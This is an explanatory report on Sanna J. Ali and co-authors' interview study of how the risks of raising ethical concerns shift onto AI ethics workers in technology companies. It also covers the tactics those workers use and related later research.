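# Sanna J. Ali on the individualization of risk among AI ethics workers

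## The study and what it means by the individualization of risk

Many large technology companies employ people to bring ethical aims such as fairness into the AI products that other teams build. These ethics workers can advise, but they usually cannot stop a launch or order a change. A worker who thinks a product will do harm therefore has to speak up and persuade others, and may face a stalled career, months of stress or a lost job as a result. The company, which published the ethical principles and earns the revenue, bears little of this risk. Sanna J. Ali and three co-authors called this pattern the individualization of risk.

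Ali, Christin and colleagues presented the argument in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Chicago in June 2023. The same research is one of two case studies in Ali's Stanford dissertation, *Relational work, post-bureaucracy, and inequality in Silicon Valley* (2023); the other concerns staff at WeWork, the coworking company. In December 2023, Ali, Christin and colleagues summarized the findings in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

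HAI also gave the project a seed grant, which Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), a news article about the study, describes as partial funding. Three of the four authors were at Stanford: Ali, Angèle Christin, who supervised the dissertation, and Riitta Katila, a professor of management science. The fourth, Andrew Smart, worked on responsible AI at Google and so was paid by the industry under study. The paper nonetheless reports that many interviewees pointed to the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as proof of the danger. Ali had also worked in the industry, doing user research at Meta, Amazon and Pinterest before her doctorate, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's biographical page *Sanna Ali*.

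### Decoupling and the ethics entrepreneur

Critics had already called corporate AI principles vague and toothless, and some had dismissed the whole effort as "ethics washing". Ali and colleagues wanted to know what happens inside a company after it publishes its principles and hires ethics experts. They took two ideas from neo-institutional theory, a branch of sociology that studies how organizations respond to society's expectations.

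The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the first idea, decoupling, in 1977. An organization under outside pressure adopts formal policies that make it look legitimate but leaves its daily work much as it was. Ali and colleagues illustrate this with a school. The principal announces a policy to improve teaching but is not in the classroom, so the teachers may carry on as before. If they do adopt the new methods, the school can play down its measures of achievement, so that nobody learns whether the methods worked. In a technology company, senior leadership is like the principal and the product teams are like the teachers. Meyer and Rowan also observed, in a point that bears directly on ethics workers, that where formal rules do not coordinate the work, individuals have to sort things out informally, and a talent for getting along with people becomes valuable.

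The school example contains two gaps, one between the policy and what people do, and another between what they do and the results. Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that the second gap, between means and ends, had become the more common and more consequential. Outside demands for transparency make it embarrassing for an organization to ignore its own policy, so it complies, but with little effect. They expected this where results are hard to measure, where insiders champion an outside cause, and where the organization answers to conflicting demands. They also predicted that it would complicate internal structures, keep organizations in perpetual reform, and draw resources away from core goals.

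Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a good candidate for this means–ends gap. That is reasonable, because nobody agrees on how to measure fairness and the people who press for it are insiders promoting a cause from outside the company. But much of what their interviewees described looks like the simpler gap between policy and practice. If a company has a fairness team and product managers are free to ignore its advice, the policy is not reaching practice at all. A compulsory review would close that gap, but it might not close the means–ends gap, because a company could hold compulsory reviews for years and still ship the same products.

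The second idea, institutional entrepreneurship, comes from a 1988 work by the sociologist Paul DiMaggio. An "institution" in this sense is a settled rule or practice, and an institutional entrepreneur is someone who sets out to replace one, whether or not they found a business. The entrepreneur first breaks with the existing practice, then gets others to adopt the alternative as normal by naming a failing in the organization, justifying a remedy and building a coalition behind it.

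DiMaggio, however, meant "organized actors with sufficient resources". Hardy and Maguire's (2016) survey of later research, *Institutional Entrepreneurship and Change in Fields*, explains why this condition matters. People at the centre of a field have the power to change it but little motive, because the current arrangements suit them, while those at the edge want change but lack the power to make it. Ethics workers, as Ali and her co-authors describe them, are at the edge. They lack authority, and often money, staff and time.

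Ali and her coauthors use the term "ethics entrepreneur" for an ethics worker who must win change by persuasion. Decoupling explains why the job exists without the power to do it, and institutional entrepreneurship describes what the worker does instead. Persuasion matters all the more in Silicon Valley companies because their structure is flat, so people settle many decisions through dialogue and influence, and rank counts for less. The ethics entrepreneur is an odd case of DiMaggio's institutional entrepreneur because their only resources are personal: goodwill with engineers, a reputation for being reasonable, and a manager's patience. Ali and her coauthors do not put it in quite these terms, but this is the most natural way to get from their theory to their claim about risk.

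Hardy and Maguire warn that research on institutional entrepreneurs tends to turn into stories about heroes. Ali and colleagues mostly avoid this. They find some hope in the idea that committed employees can gradually change a company, but in the same passage they caution against relying on individuals where collective action and structural reform are needed.

### The interviews

The fieldwork began in 2022 with about 40 hours of observation at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. The researchers also listed 85 professionals to approach, adding names to get a range of positions, social backgrounds and types of company. They found more people through participants' referrals and LinkedIn's suggestions, and contacted more than 150 in all. Twenty-five gave interviews. Many of the others declined, citing non-disclosure agreements, advice from their company's lawyers or worries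 about privacy.

Ali conducted all the interviews herself by video call, and each lasted 30 to 70 minutes. She recorded 21 of them. The other four interviewees refused to be recorded because the subject was sensitive and they saw a risk to their positions, so she relied on detailed notes. The paper uses pseudonyms for all the interviewees, including Sam, Dave and Ayesha, who are quoted most often, and disguises their employers.

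Of the 25 people in the sample, 24 held graduate degrees, in fields from computer science to the humanities. Sixty percent were men and about half were white; the rest were Asian or Pacific Islander, South Asian, Middle Eastern or Black. Most were between their late twenties and mid-forties. Some worked on dedicated responsible AI teams and others on trust and safety or civic integrity teams. Their employers were technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees, so the sample does not include start-ups.

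Four of the 25 interviewees did not work on responsible AI. Ali interviewed them to hear from the kind of machine learning staff whom ethics workers have to deal with. In the policy brief, Ali and colleagues loosely describe all the interviewees as "25 AI ethics practitioners", but Stanford HAI says 21 had experience of responsible AI work (not necessarily the same 21 whom Ali recorded).

The news article and the paper also differ on how the study used theory, and the paper is the better guide. Stanford HAI reports that Ali hypothesized in advance that principles would be decoupled from product work, and that many of the predictions "panned out", as if the study had tested a theory. Ali and colleagues describe a more exploratory method, abductive analysis. They began with fairly open questions about tools, colleagues and organizational structure, looked for patterns in the answers, and then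 went back over the material with neo-institutional theory in mind. The theory is an interpretation that fits the interviews, but the interviews were not a strong test of it.

A sample like this is good evidence about how a process works. People in different companies and jobs described the same obstacles (launch deadlines, performance metrics and constant reorganizations), so those obstacles very likely exist. The interviews can show in some detail how one obstacle leads to another, and they also show what ethics workers fear and what they do about it.

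The interviews cannot show how often companies punish people for raising concerns. The researchers did not choose the sample at random, and they had no personnel records to check people's accounts against. The sample could be biased in either direction. Non-disclosure agreements may have kept away the people with the worst experiences, while people who had a grievance or had already left may have been more willing to talk. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether an ethics worker runs more risk than, for example, a security engineer who asks for a delay.

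The claim that the risk is greater for people from marginalized backgrounds needs particular care because it rests on what "many participants" said and on the detailed testimony of a few, above all Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies. The paper does not break down the interviewees' experiences by race or gender, and with 25 people a breakdown would not prove much.

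The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, who were not part of the interview sample, and asked about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. Six replies from acquaintances are weak evidence, and Ali and colleagues treat them only as a hint that ethics workers may be more isolated than the interviews suggest, leaving the question to later research.

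### A working definition

Ali and colleagues never define "individualization of risk", though the phrase appears in the paper's title and in a section heading. That section does contain three parts of a definition. First, companies judge employees by metrics and launch dates, so time spent on an ethical concern can hurt a career. Second, no procedure obliges anyone to act on the concern. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, called it risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it", because doing so "was not built into the process". Third, the person who raises the concern is unprotected. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer, left after seeing that he might one day have to act as a whistleblower there without any protection.

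In the rest of this report, "the individualization of risk" means that the risk of raising an ethical concern shifts from the company to the employee who raises it.

"Risk" here means risk to the employee. It is separate from the harm a biased product might do to the public, although that harm is usually the reason for speaking up. It is also distinct from the workload. Ali and colleagues write that companies put "the onus on individuals", by which they mean first of all the work of getting ethics into products. That work becomes risky when the company assigns it without giving the employee authority or protection.

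"Shift" here means a difference from what would happen under a formal procedure, since the study did not track a change over time. Interviewees often had in mind the privacy and security checks that many companies already require. An ethics worker who reports a flaw without such a check seems to be making trouble, at least to a team with a deadline, whereas a reviewer who reports a similar flaw in a required check is doing their job.

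The definition covers both harms that people have experienced and harms that they only expect, but the paper has more direct evidence of the first. Interviewees described stress and hostility from their own experience. They mostly described retaliation by employers as something they feared or had seen happen to others, and no one quoted in the paper reports losing a job over an ethical concern. Fear of retaliation is itself a harm, and it can keep people quiet even if they would not have been punished, but it does not show how companies actually behave.

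### Earlier uses in sociology

Sociologists wrote about the individualization of risk long before AI ethics jobs existed. In *Risk Society*, the German sociologist Beck (1992) described the "individualization of risks and contradictions produced by institutions and society". He argued that modern people have to plan their own lives, choosing an education, a job and a family form that earlier generations had largely inherited, and then answer for the results even where institutions caused them. The misfortunes that typically disrupted people's lives used to be events for which they bore no responsibility, such as war or the death of a spouse. Now they are more often events that count as personal failure, such as unemployment or divorce. Burgess (2017), in *Individualization Revisited*, writes that identity has become a task, with each individual responsible for performing it and for the consequences.

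The ethics worker fits Beck's account fairly well. A company promises fairness and also promises investors frequent launches, and when the two promises conflict, one employee has to deal with it. But people in Beck's account come to see the outcome as their own doing, whereas Dave and Sam knew that the way their companies were organized was at fault. Burgess recounts that critics faulted Beck for playing down class and unequal access to resources. That objection has less force against Ali and her co-authors, because unequal exposure is central to their claim.

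A closer parallel is *Venture Labor* (Neff, 2012), a study of employees in New York's "Silicon Alley" during the dot-com boom of the 1990s. They put time, energy and personal resources into their jobs as if they owned the firm, and Neff connected their behaviour to a wider shift of economic risk from collective to individual responsibility. *Entrepreneuring the Good Life?* (Robinson, 2017), which introduces a set of essays on the book, defines venture labor as the "explicit expression of entrepreneurial values by non-entrepreneurs". That phrase could also describe the ethics entrepreneur, but the stakes are very different. The dot-com employees took risks partly in the hope of money or satisfying work, whereas an ethics worker who succeeds in delaying a harmful product mostly benefits strangers and may annoy colleagues.

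Ali and colleagues cite neither Beck nor Neff's *Venture Labor*. The only work by Neff they cite is a 2004 chapter on flat organizations, written with David Stark, which they use to explain why influence matters so much in Silicon Valley.

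## How the risk passes from the company to the worker

Most of the ethics workers Ali interviewed found product teams agreeable. Kate, a PhD student who had held ethics roles at several companies, said people told her they were happy to help. Sam met "pressure to get this thing out" but no antagonism. Some teams did react defensively or treated a concern as "somebody else's problem". But in Ali and colleagues' explanation, the worker bears the risk of raising a concern even when everyone acts in good faith, mainly because of who has authority, who controls the schedule, what earns a promotion and how often teams change.

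### Authority, time and promotion

The risk starts to pass to workers when leaders don't give ethics work their buy-in, meaning active support in the form of authority, staff, money and time. Sienna, a social scientist who had worked at two large technology companies, found buy-in hard to get because neither the law nor the research is clear about what fairness requires, which made it difficult to argue that the company had to do any particular thing. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, blamed incentives, saying that no vice-president would stand up for an ethics team that was "getting in the way of somebody's product launch" because nobody at the top gained from doing so. Clearer law would help a lot if Sienna is right, but if Morgan is right, it would help only where executives stood to lose something by breaking it.

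Ayesha, who was a little more generous, said there must have been some buy-in, or the company would not have formed her team. But the team also needed mandatory reviews early in development, the authority to order changes before a launch, and people and time for jobs such as labelling data.

Siva, a director at a large technology company, did not work on AI ethics. When Ali asked whether he had ever consulted his company's fairness team, he bristled. He said that small teams could not audit every product, that each team had its own standards, and that "launches are reviewed". He denied ever having noticed a fairness problem around a launch and explained that the company was "well-managed". Academics had criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He has a point about scale, though it supports expanding the fairness team as much as ignoring it. Siva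 is only one director, but his answer suggests how a lack of complaints can look like good management to someone in his position.

Below the leadership, product managers control the time and money. John, who dealt with compliance staff, said a fairness problem might require a new dataset, new labels for an old one, or the people and hours to run an evaluation. If leadership has set nothing aside for this, the ethics worker has to ask the product manager to pay for it from the project's budget. But the product manager is working towards a launch date that leadership chose with investors' expectations in mind.

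Teams also tended to consult ethics staff late, often after training the model, when changes are hardest to make. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought early contact would remove most of the resulting anger and wondered why teams waited. Ali and colleagues suggest that teams wait because companies run ethics and product development as separate activities with separate aims. A simpler explanation, compatible with theirs, is that nothing required teams to consult ethics staff earlier.

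Promotion has the same effect. Companies judge their teams by a "North Star" metric, a main measure such as revenue or monthly users. Dave said that however much people want to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way". Early on, someone had told him that if he could ever get the chief executive to tie one North Star metric to fairness, it would change everything.

Without such a metric, the burden of proof falls on whoever has the concern. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to look for evidence that the platform caused real-world harm, while the product teams did not have to show that their features were harmless. Evidence of harm had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw any that met this standard, and the company's data systems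 were poorly suited to producing it.

Ethics workers had trouble even when engineers were willing. One interviewee recommended fairness toolkits, which compare how well a model works for different demographic groups. The engineers asked him for the pass mark ("Is it 80%? 85%?"), and often there wasn't one. Other teams assumed that any fairness work would make their models less accurate. Dave often heard this worry but did not find it true in practice.

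### Reorganizations

A reorganization, or "reorg", changes teams, managers or reporting lines. James had three bosses during his three-month internship and could not find out what the company had already tried, so he risked repeating old projects. He thought that managers had borrowed the habit of reorganizing from product testing, and that they believed they could run "constant A/B tests on your personnel". In an A/B test, a company shows users two versions of a page and keeps the one that performs better.

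Ali and colleagues add that reorgs can break the relationships that ethics workers have spent time building. This is partly their inference, though a sensible one, since James complained mostly about lost knowledge. A worker without authority depends on goodwill and has to build it again with a new product manager when a friendly one moves on. A security reviewer whose approval is compulsory loses much less, because the new manager needs that approval too.

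A reorg can also move the ethics team itself. In late August, the trade publication DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into its global affairs organization, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside Google feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that supports whistleblowers, also mentions a fear about lost access in its notice *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The DIGITIMES report came about three weeks after Pichai and Hassabis announced changes to DeepMind's teams in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026).

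These were fears about a move that had not yet happened, so they are not evidence of its results. The fear about access seems the most serious, given what Ali's interviewees said about hearing of problems too late. The move could make the team more or less independent. The team would no longer sit inside the laboratory whose models it examines, which might make criticism easier, but it would sit with colleagues whose job is to present the company well to governments.

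### An illustration: a biased model two weeks before launch

In a hypothetical case, a company has built a model that shortlists job applicants and plans to launch it in two weeks. A late test shows that the model shortlists 60 of every 100 qualified men but only 45 of every 100 qualified women. Fixing the model will take a month.

Suppose first that review is compulsory. A few of Ali's interviewees described such a process, in which the team fills in an impact assessment at the start and a committee must approve any product that counts as a "sensitive use". The product manager has known about the review for months. The reviewer reports the two numbers, the committee withholds approval, and the launch slips. The product manager may well be annoyed, but the reviewer has only done their job, and would have been at fault for leaving the numbers out. If the committee approved the model anyway,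 qualified women would still lose out, but the committee would be responsible for that decision, not the reviewer.

Now suppose there is no review, and a junior employee on the fairness team happened to run the test. She has to ask the product manager for a delay. He asks how big a gap would be acceptable, and she has no official figure. He asks what the gap will cost the company, and she can't prove that either. The engineer who would have backed her changed teams in last month's reorg. She can drop the matter or take it to the product manager's boss.

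The model and the test result are the same as before, but every option now has a downside for her. If she drops the problem and a journalist later finds it, she is the employee who knew. If she goes to the boss and loses, she has annoyed people whose help she will need next time. If she wins, the team misses its quarterly target and everyone knows why, while the women who benefit will never hear of her.

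### The chain in later research

Nearly all of Ali's interviewees were ethics workers, whereas Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, interviewed AI and software engineers in start-ups, large technology companies, financial services and university research teams. The engineers could see ethical problems and often wanted to act on them, but could not change the products accordingly. The paper calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and reports it for every participant.

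It names five causes. Engineers who work far from the end user feel that responsibility lies elsewhere. Companies hand ethics over to tools and checkboxes. Leaders reward speed over rigour. Commercial pressure wears down people's ethical motivation. And companies ask engineers to make ethical judgments they haven't been trained to make. The point about speed closely matches what Ali's interviewees said about launches and metrics. The point about checkboxes shows a risk in the illustration above, since a compulsory review protects the reviewer even if it does nothing for the public.

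One engineer thought all the concerns were valid but that "none of them get raised". Alessia Vlasceanu, the lead researcher, describes organizations where "raising concerns costs you professionally" in the University of Manchester's press release for the study, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026). This supports Ali's chain well, since it comes from a different occupation and includes start-ups, which Ali's sample did not. It is weaker evidence that companies actually punish people, because if engineers rarely raise concerns, most of them expect the professional harm or have seen it happen to others, rather than experienced it themselves. Neither the abstract nor the press release gives the number of interviews, so it is hard to judge how strong a finding about "every participant" is. The researchers plan a larger survey of engineers.

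Some companies may have changed since then. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and found more formal roles and routines from 2023 onwards. In a couple of recent studies, some practitioners' own performance targets included good documentation of how models perform, so some of their ethics work now counts towards promotion. But Deng and colleagues also describe organizational support as uneven, so a worker's exposure probably depends a good deal on the employer.

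### What the worker stands to lose

The evidence for stalled careers is mostly indirect. Ali and colleagues reason that if a company promotes people for launching on time and improving metrics, an employee who spends time on a concern that might delay the product risks their career. Dave spoke of the revenue or user numbers "that your job depends on". But nobody quoted in the paper describes missing a promotion, and Vlasceanu's remark about professional repercussions doesn't include an example. The incentive to avoid delays is well documented, but it is unknown how much raising a concern harms a career.

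The evidence for stress is better because people described their own experience of it. Dave expected that if a problem surfaced close to a launch, he would be the one to see it and have to tell the team to "pull the plug". His employer did not really acknowledge the strain this caused, and he eventually left. The company had in effect given the decision about a launch to people who, he noticed, were often "not senior enough to be making those decisions".

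Malone-Gawu (2025) reports something similar, called emotional and moral fatigue, in *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation on how practitioners deal with AI bias. An AI architect described getting tired of bringing up fairness when every meeting ended with performance targets and deadlines. Others spoke of "ethical fatigue", the strain of caring about something their organization treats as impractical. Malone-Gawu suggests that over time people withdraw or talk themselves into accepting how things are done.

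The study is small, and its reported number of participants varies from nine in the abstract to ten in the participant table and eleven in another passage. Six of the ten people in the table are founders or consultants. Founders do not have to fear a manager's judgment the way Dave did, so the dissertation supports the claim about exhaustion better than the claim about risk from an employer.

Exposure is a different harm from stress because it depends on what other people notice. Sam's worry about being "very loud" was about exposure, and she noted that slowing a product down meant appealing to leadership. Someone who bypasses a product team to do this stands out even if everyone stays polite. The paper does not record what, if anything, happened to Sam as a result, or why she later left the company.

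Finally, Ali and colleagues warn that these burdens could push people out through exhaustion or retaliation, meaning punishment by an employer for raising a concern. Dave's departure is a fairly clear example of leaving under strain, but the paper quotes no first-hand case of retaliation.

The jobs may also have become less secure. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig tracked jobs in what the non-profit All Tech Is Human calls the "Responsible Tech" field. Roles focused on ethics, such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor, fell from 58 percent of these jobs in 2021 to 8 percent by 2025, while technical compliance roles came to dominate. Because these figures are shares, they don't show how many ethics jobs disappeared, or that anyone lost one for speaking up. The growth in compliance roles might help workers, because a compliance officer can point to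 a legal requirement, which an ethicist often can't do. But an ethics specialist who saw ethics roles shrinking as a share of the field would have good reason to hesitate before annoying an employer.

People's reluctance to talk to Ali is also evidence, though only of perceived risk. The clearest case is the four interviewees who were willing to talk but refused to be recorded. Several others worried that readers might identify them, especially if they still worked in the industry.

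The many refusals to be interviewed are harder to interpret, and they should not all be attributed to fear of retaliation. Non-disclosure agreements and lawyers' advice about intellectual property can silence an employee who has no ethical concern. Some people gave no reason, and many people ignore messages from researchers they have never met. A non-disclosure agreement still makes it legally risky for an employee to describe a problem to outsiders, whatever the company's purpose in asking for it.

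### Why marginalized workers may carry more

Ali and colleagues argue that the risk is greater for people from marginalized backgrounds, and Ayesha's account suggests two reasons. One is that these workers speak up more often. In her experience, the people who treated AI ethics as a vocation mostly had marginalized identities, because the work "hits differently" for someone who has faced discrimination. She often felt she had to say something when she saw a serious wrong, even one elsewhere in the company that had nothing to do with her team.

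The other reason is that each occasion may be harder on them. Ayesha described an engineering culture in which people feel free to "tear people down instead of providing thoughtful criticism". Some of the pushback she met in professional settings reminded her of white supremacist and misogynist threads on Reddit. She felt that her position did not allow her to shut it down, and that she had to stay "very thoughtful and diplomatic and graceful about it". If both reasons hold, their effects compound, because the same person raises more concerns and suffers more each time.

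This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Ayesha is the only interviewee the paper quotes on the point, and Ali and colleagues do not compare groups quantitatively. The paper's most detailed description of stress comes from Dave, a white man.

Malone-Gawu makes a similar claim, that women and racial minorities felt more strain when colleagues expected them to speak for inclusion on otherwise homogeneous teams. The claim rests partly on the dissertation's own interviews, though the later discussion also draws on earlier scholarship. Malone-Gawu supports it with a quotation ("You end up being the conscience in the room, and that gets heavy") but does not say which participant it came from, and the table of participants lists job titles without race or gender. The dissertation therefore adds one or two more accounts in favour of the claim, but does not compare these workers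 with others.

The wider literature offers limited evidence on how risk differs between groups. Deng and colleagues found that only 43 percent of the studies they reviewed reported participants' gender and race, and in many of those the researchers acknowledged that they had too many white, male and Western participants.

Many of Ali's interviewees instead made the point with the famous case of Timnit Gebru, a Black woman who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. She had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, and Google managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She replied with a list of conditions and wrote that if Google could not meet them, she would work out a date to leave.

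Gebru says that she did not resign and that Google then fired her by email while she was on holiday, citing a message in which she had criticized its record on diversity to an internal group of colleagues. Google says that she resigned. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI division, told staff that she had submitted the paper too late for proper internal review, that it left out relevant research, and that the company had declined her conditions and accepted her decision to leave. Ali and colleagues use the neutral word "departure", although the headline of the *Guardian* article they cite describes it as a firing.

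The case differs from the chain in important ways, since Gebru was a senior researcher with an international reputation and the dispute was about a publication, not a product launch. One disputed case also cannot show whether Google would have treated a white man in her position differently. But ethics workers understandably took the case as a warning. If someone so prominent could lose her position within days of a dispute, a junior employee unknown outside the company could hardly expect to do better.

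## How workers raise concerns without authority

Ethics workers who took Gebru's departure as a warning still needed product teams to change things, so Ali's interviewees mostly described quiet persuasion. Their tactics included choosing whom to approach and how often, and trying to make requests that a busy team could easily accept.

### Getting a hearing

Dave began by looking for "a certain personality on the team" whom the others tended to follow. Then he worked with the team's manager and a machine learning engineer who knew the team to decide who needed to attend when he presented his results. This approach makes sense in a flat company, but he had to spend time networking before anyone had discussed the ethical problem. A reorganization could also make much of what he had learned useless.

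Workers at other companies use similar methods. For *RAI Advocacy* (2025), Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 self-described advocates for responsible AI (RAI). Sixteen worked at the same company as two of the researchers. Only eight had responsible AI in their job descriptions, and the rest volunteered or spoke up when an issue arose. The researchers sorted the advocates' methods into 14 strategies for dealing with five challenges, such as colleagues who knew nothing about responsible AI or who saw its advocates as adversaries. One advocate used a version of Dave's tactic for executives. If a leader cares most about customer feedback, the advocate finds out who usually delivers it and gets that person to present customers' views on responsible AI.

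Ayesha needed engineers' help but could not take up too much of their time, so she had to limit how often she "pinged" them. Holding back protects the goodwill she will need for later requests, but some questions then go unasked or wait too long. She also had to guess how often she could ask each engineer.

Other interviewees worked closely with teams that cared and sometimes gave up entirely on teams that were indifferent or frustrated. An advocate in Duran and colleagues' study did the same after realizing "how draining it is to work with those that don't care". This is a sensible use of limited time and probably gets more done per hour. The main downside is for the public, because a team that doesn't want to hear about harm may be building the product that most needs checking.

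When colleagues were hostile, Ayesha stayed diplomatic. An angry reply might have ended the cooperation she depended on and let the team argue about her tone and ignore her point. But staying diplomatic meant she had to put up with the hostility, while the people responsible for it faced no consequences.

Diplomacy and preparation do not always help. One advocate whom Duran and colleagues interviewed had worked with several managers on the business case for a responsible AI goal before presenting it to an executive. The advocate argued that customers cared about the issue, but the executive took this as a claim that the company's technology was racist and "kept bringing it back to race and racism".

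### Making the request easier to accept

Kate picked up each company's jargon and very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics", which she considered loaded words. She told product teams that she was there to help them "make a better product", because in her experience everyone could support that. This would be a fairly honest argument for the hiring model in the earlier illustration, since a model that overlooks qualified women is bad at finding qualified applicants. But it is hard to use this argument to raise a harm that doesn't make the product worse for the company or its customers.

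Several advocates in Duran and colleagues' study also avoided the language of responsible AI. One told a new team, "I'm not here to block you". Another asked colleagues to imagine three things going wrong a year from now and work out how to reduce the risk. This exercise may be a better method than Kate's because it drops the label but still has colleagues discuss possible harms.

These methods are older than most AI ethics teams. For *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work*, Wong (2021) interviewed people at large American technology companies who research and design how customers use a product, and observed their meetups. These workers tried to make room for their own expertise on social values, show colleagues why values mattered to their work, and change how their companies operated. Wong called the resistance "soft" because it often relied on the industry's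 own way of thinking. Wong's earlier dissertation, *Values by Design Imaginaries* (2020), describes the same workers as subtly subverting existing practices while appearing to conduct business as usual. Kate's offer of a better product fits that description.

Some of Ali's interviewees focused on making automated ethics tools as easy to use as possible. An engineer who can run a check quickly has less reason to refuse, and the ethics worker doesn't have to ask for a favour each time. But somebody has to build and maintain the tool, and the tool can check only what it can measure. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) argues more broadly that tools, the usual remedy in research on human–computer interaction, do not address problems such as unequal power or pressure from business priorities.

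Gabriel wanted teams to consult him early. Interviewees had good experiences when they reviewed a product at the idea stage, because their suggestions could still shape the design and there was no imminent launch to delay. Early review is little trouble for the team, but the ethics worker has to know that the project exists. Without a compulsory review, they depend on somebody telling them. An early conversation also can't catch a bias that appears only after the team has trained the model.

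Before suggesting a fix, some workers spent time "pre-emptively assuaging" colleagues' fears that it would make the model less accurate or reduce revenue. Dave could do this honestly because, in his experience, the fixes had not made models worse. But a worker who wins agreement by promising that fairness has no drawbacks will be in a weak position when a fix does reduce accuracy.

Several interviewees were trying to define a metric for ethics or fairness. If the company judged teams by such a metric, ethics workers would no longer have to win over each team separately. Ali and colleagues point out that these workers may be trying to measure something that can't be measured, and that they could have spent the time on practices likely to help.

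Numbers seem to get engineers' attention. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. One product manager scored models from 1 to 10 and gave a low score to any that lacked a fairness analysis or an explanation of how it worked, because engineers "just don't like low scores". Others used numbers this way too but worried that numbers left out much of what fairness means.

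A data scientist in the same study had developed a fairness checklist, which the company rejected several times. Then a teammate suggested adding the questions to a privacy questionnaire that every product team already had to complete before a launch. The two of them no longer had to persuade anyone to answer the questions. Deng and colleagues call this "piggybacking", and it is probably the cleverest of these tactics because it uses authority the privacy team already has. However, everyone who described piggybacking on privacy procedures worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees, and smaller firms may have no such procedures. The data scientist also doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted leaders to give fairness its own resources.

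The study also found that managers and colleagues often overlooked the work behind such efforts. A machine learning engineer at a small start-up used her spare time to write a crash course on fairness for her colleagues. It became standard material for new employees, but keeping it up to date sometimes took several major revisions in a week. Kate's approach could make such work even easier to overlook, because the product team may get the credit for a fairness fix that she presents as an ordinary product improvement.

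### Whether fear explains the tactics

Ali and colleagues mostly attribute these tactics to workers' lack of authority, and they present personal risk as a further consequence of the same situation. The claim that workers choose quiet methods because loud ones are dangerous goes beyond this explanation and is partly an inference.

The main support for this comes from Sam, who called it risky to be loud, and Ayesha, who felt her position did not allow her to shut down hostility. Neither is quoted as saying she chose a tactic to avoid punishment, though Ayesha comes close. Similarly, the engineer who wrote the crash course told Deng and colleagues that, as a woman of colour, she often felt uncomfortable giving everyone "a lecture on why fairness should be prioritized". Duran and colleagues cite research on the "moral mum effect", the reluctance of employees to raise moral objections at work.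 Calling a colleague unethical is awkward for anyone, and harder for someone of lower status.

Lack of authority is enough to explain most of the tactics. A worker in no danger would still need to find the influential engineer, supply easy tools, ask for early consultation, calm fears about accuracy and look for a metric, because nothing obliges the team to act. It also explains why Ayesha rationed her requests, since she had only goodwill to rely on. Exhaustion and lack of time seem to be the main reasons workers dropped unwilling teams. Fear helps most in explaining Ayesha's diplomacy. It may also be one reason workers avoided the word "ethics", but Kate's stated reason was that the word makes people harder to persuade.

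One finding from Duran and colleagues fits neither explanation neatly. Some advocates worked at companies with internal responsible AI policies they could enforce, yet many avoided invoking the policy directly when they had another option. One compared the policy to a hammer and preferred to tap the nail lightly until it held, hoping somebody else would take over. This restraint has a practical reason, because people who have to keep working together often get more from each other by asking than by insisting, even when they could insist.

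The two explanations are also hard to separate, because the lack of a formal process creates both the need to persuade and, as Sam saw it, much of the danger. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare workers with similar authority but different job security, and none of these studies did.

### Where persuasion runs out

Ali and colleagues found that results depended heavily on personalities. A good relationship could resolve an issue, but someone's interests or office politics could just as easily leave it unresolved. Some of the ethics workers' colleagues acknowledged a criticism but said they would not act on it. Others tried to hand all the work to the ethics worker, which was a problem when only the product team understood the model.

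It is also unclear how well any of the tactics work on average. Duran and colleagues relied on advocates' own accounts and did not measure whether the strategies succeeded. Deng and colleagues found that only two of the 161 studies in their 2026 review used controlled experiments.

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment aimed at the people advocates find hardest to reach. They first observed an organization where a governance team patiently coached data scientists, with very little effect. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately replied that the project had none.

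The researchers then used a language model to write "sticky stories" about surprising and severe harms. In one example, a maintenance system keeps delaying repairs to a building's accessible elevator because hardly anyone uses it, until it breaks down with a disabled employee inside. Twenty-nine practitioners, most of them not already advocates, looked for possible harms in their own projects. They did one task without stories and a second with either sticky or plain stories about their own systems. Average time on the task rose from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes with the sticky stories, but only from 7.5 to 8.3 minutes with the plain ones. People who read sticky stories also added an average of 1.4 new categories of harm in the second task, compared with 0.3 for those who read plain ones.

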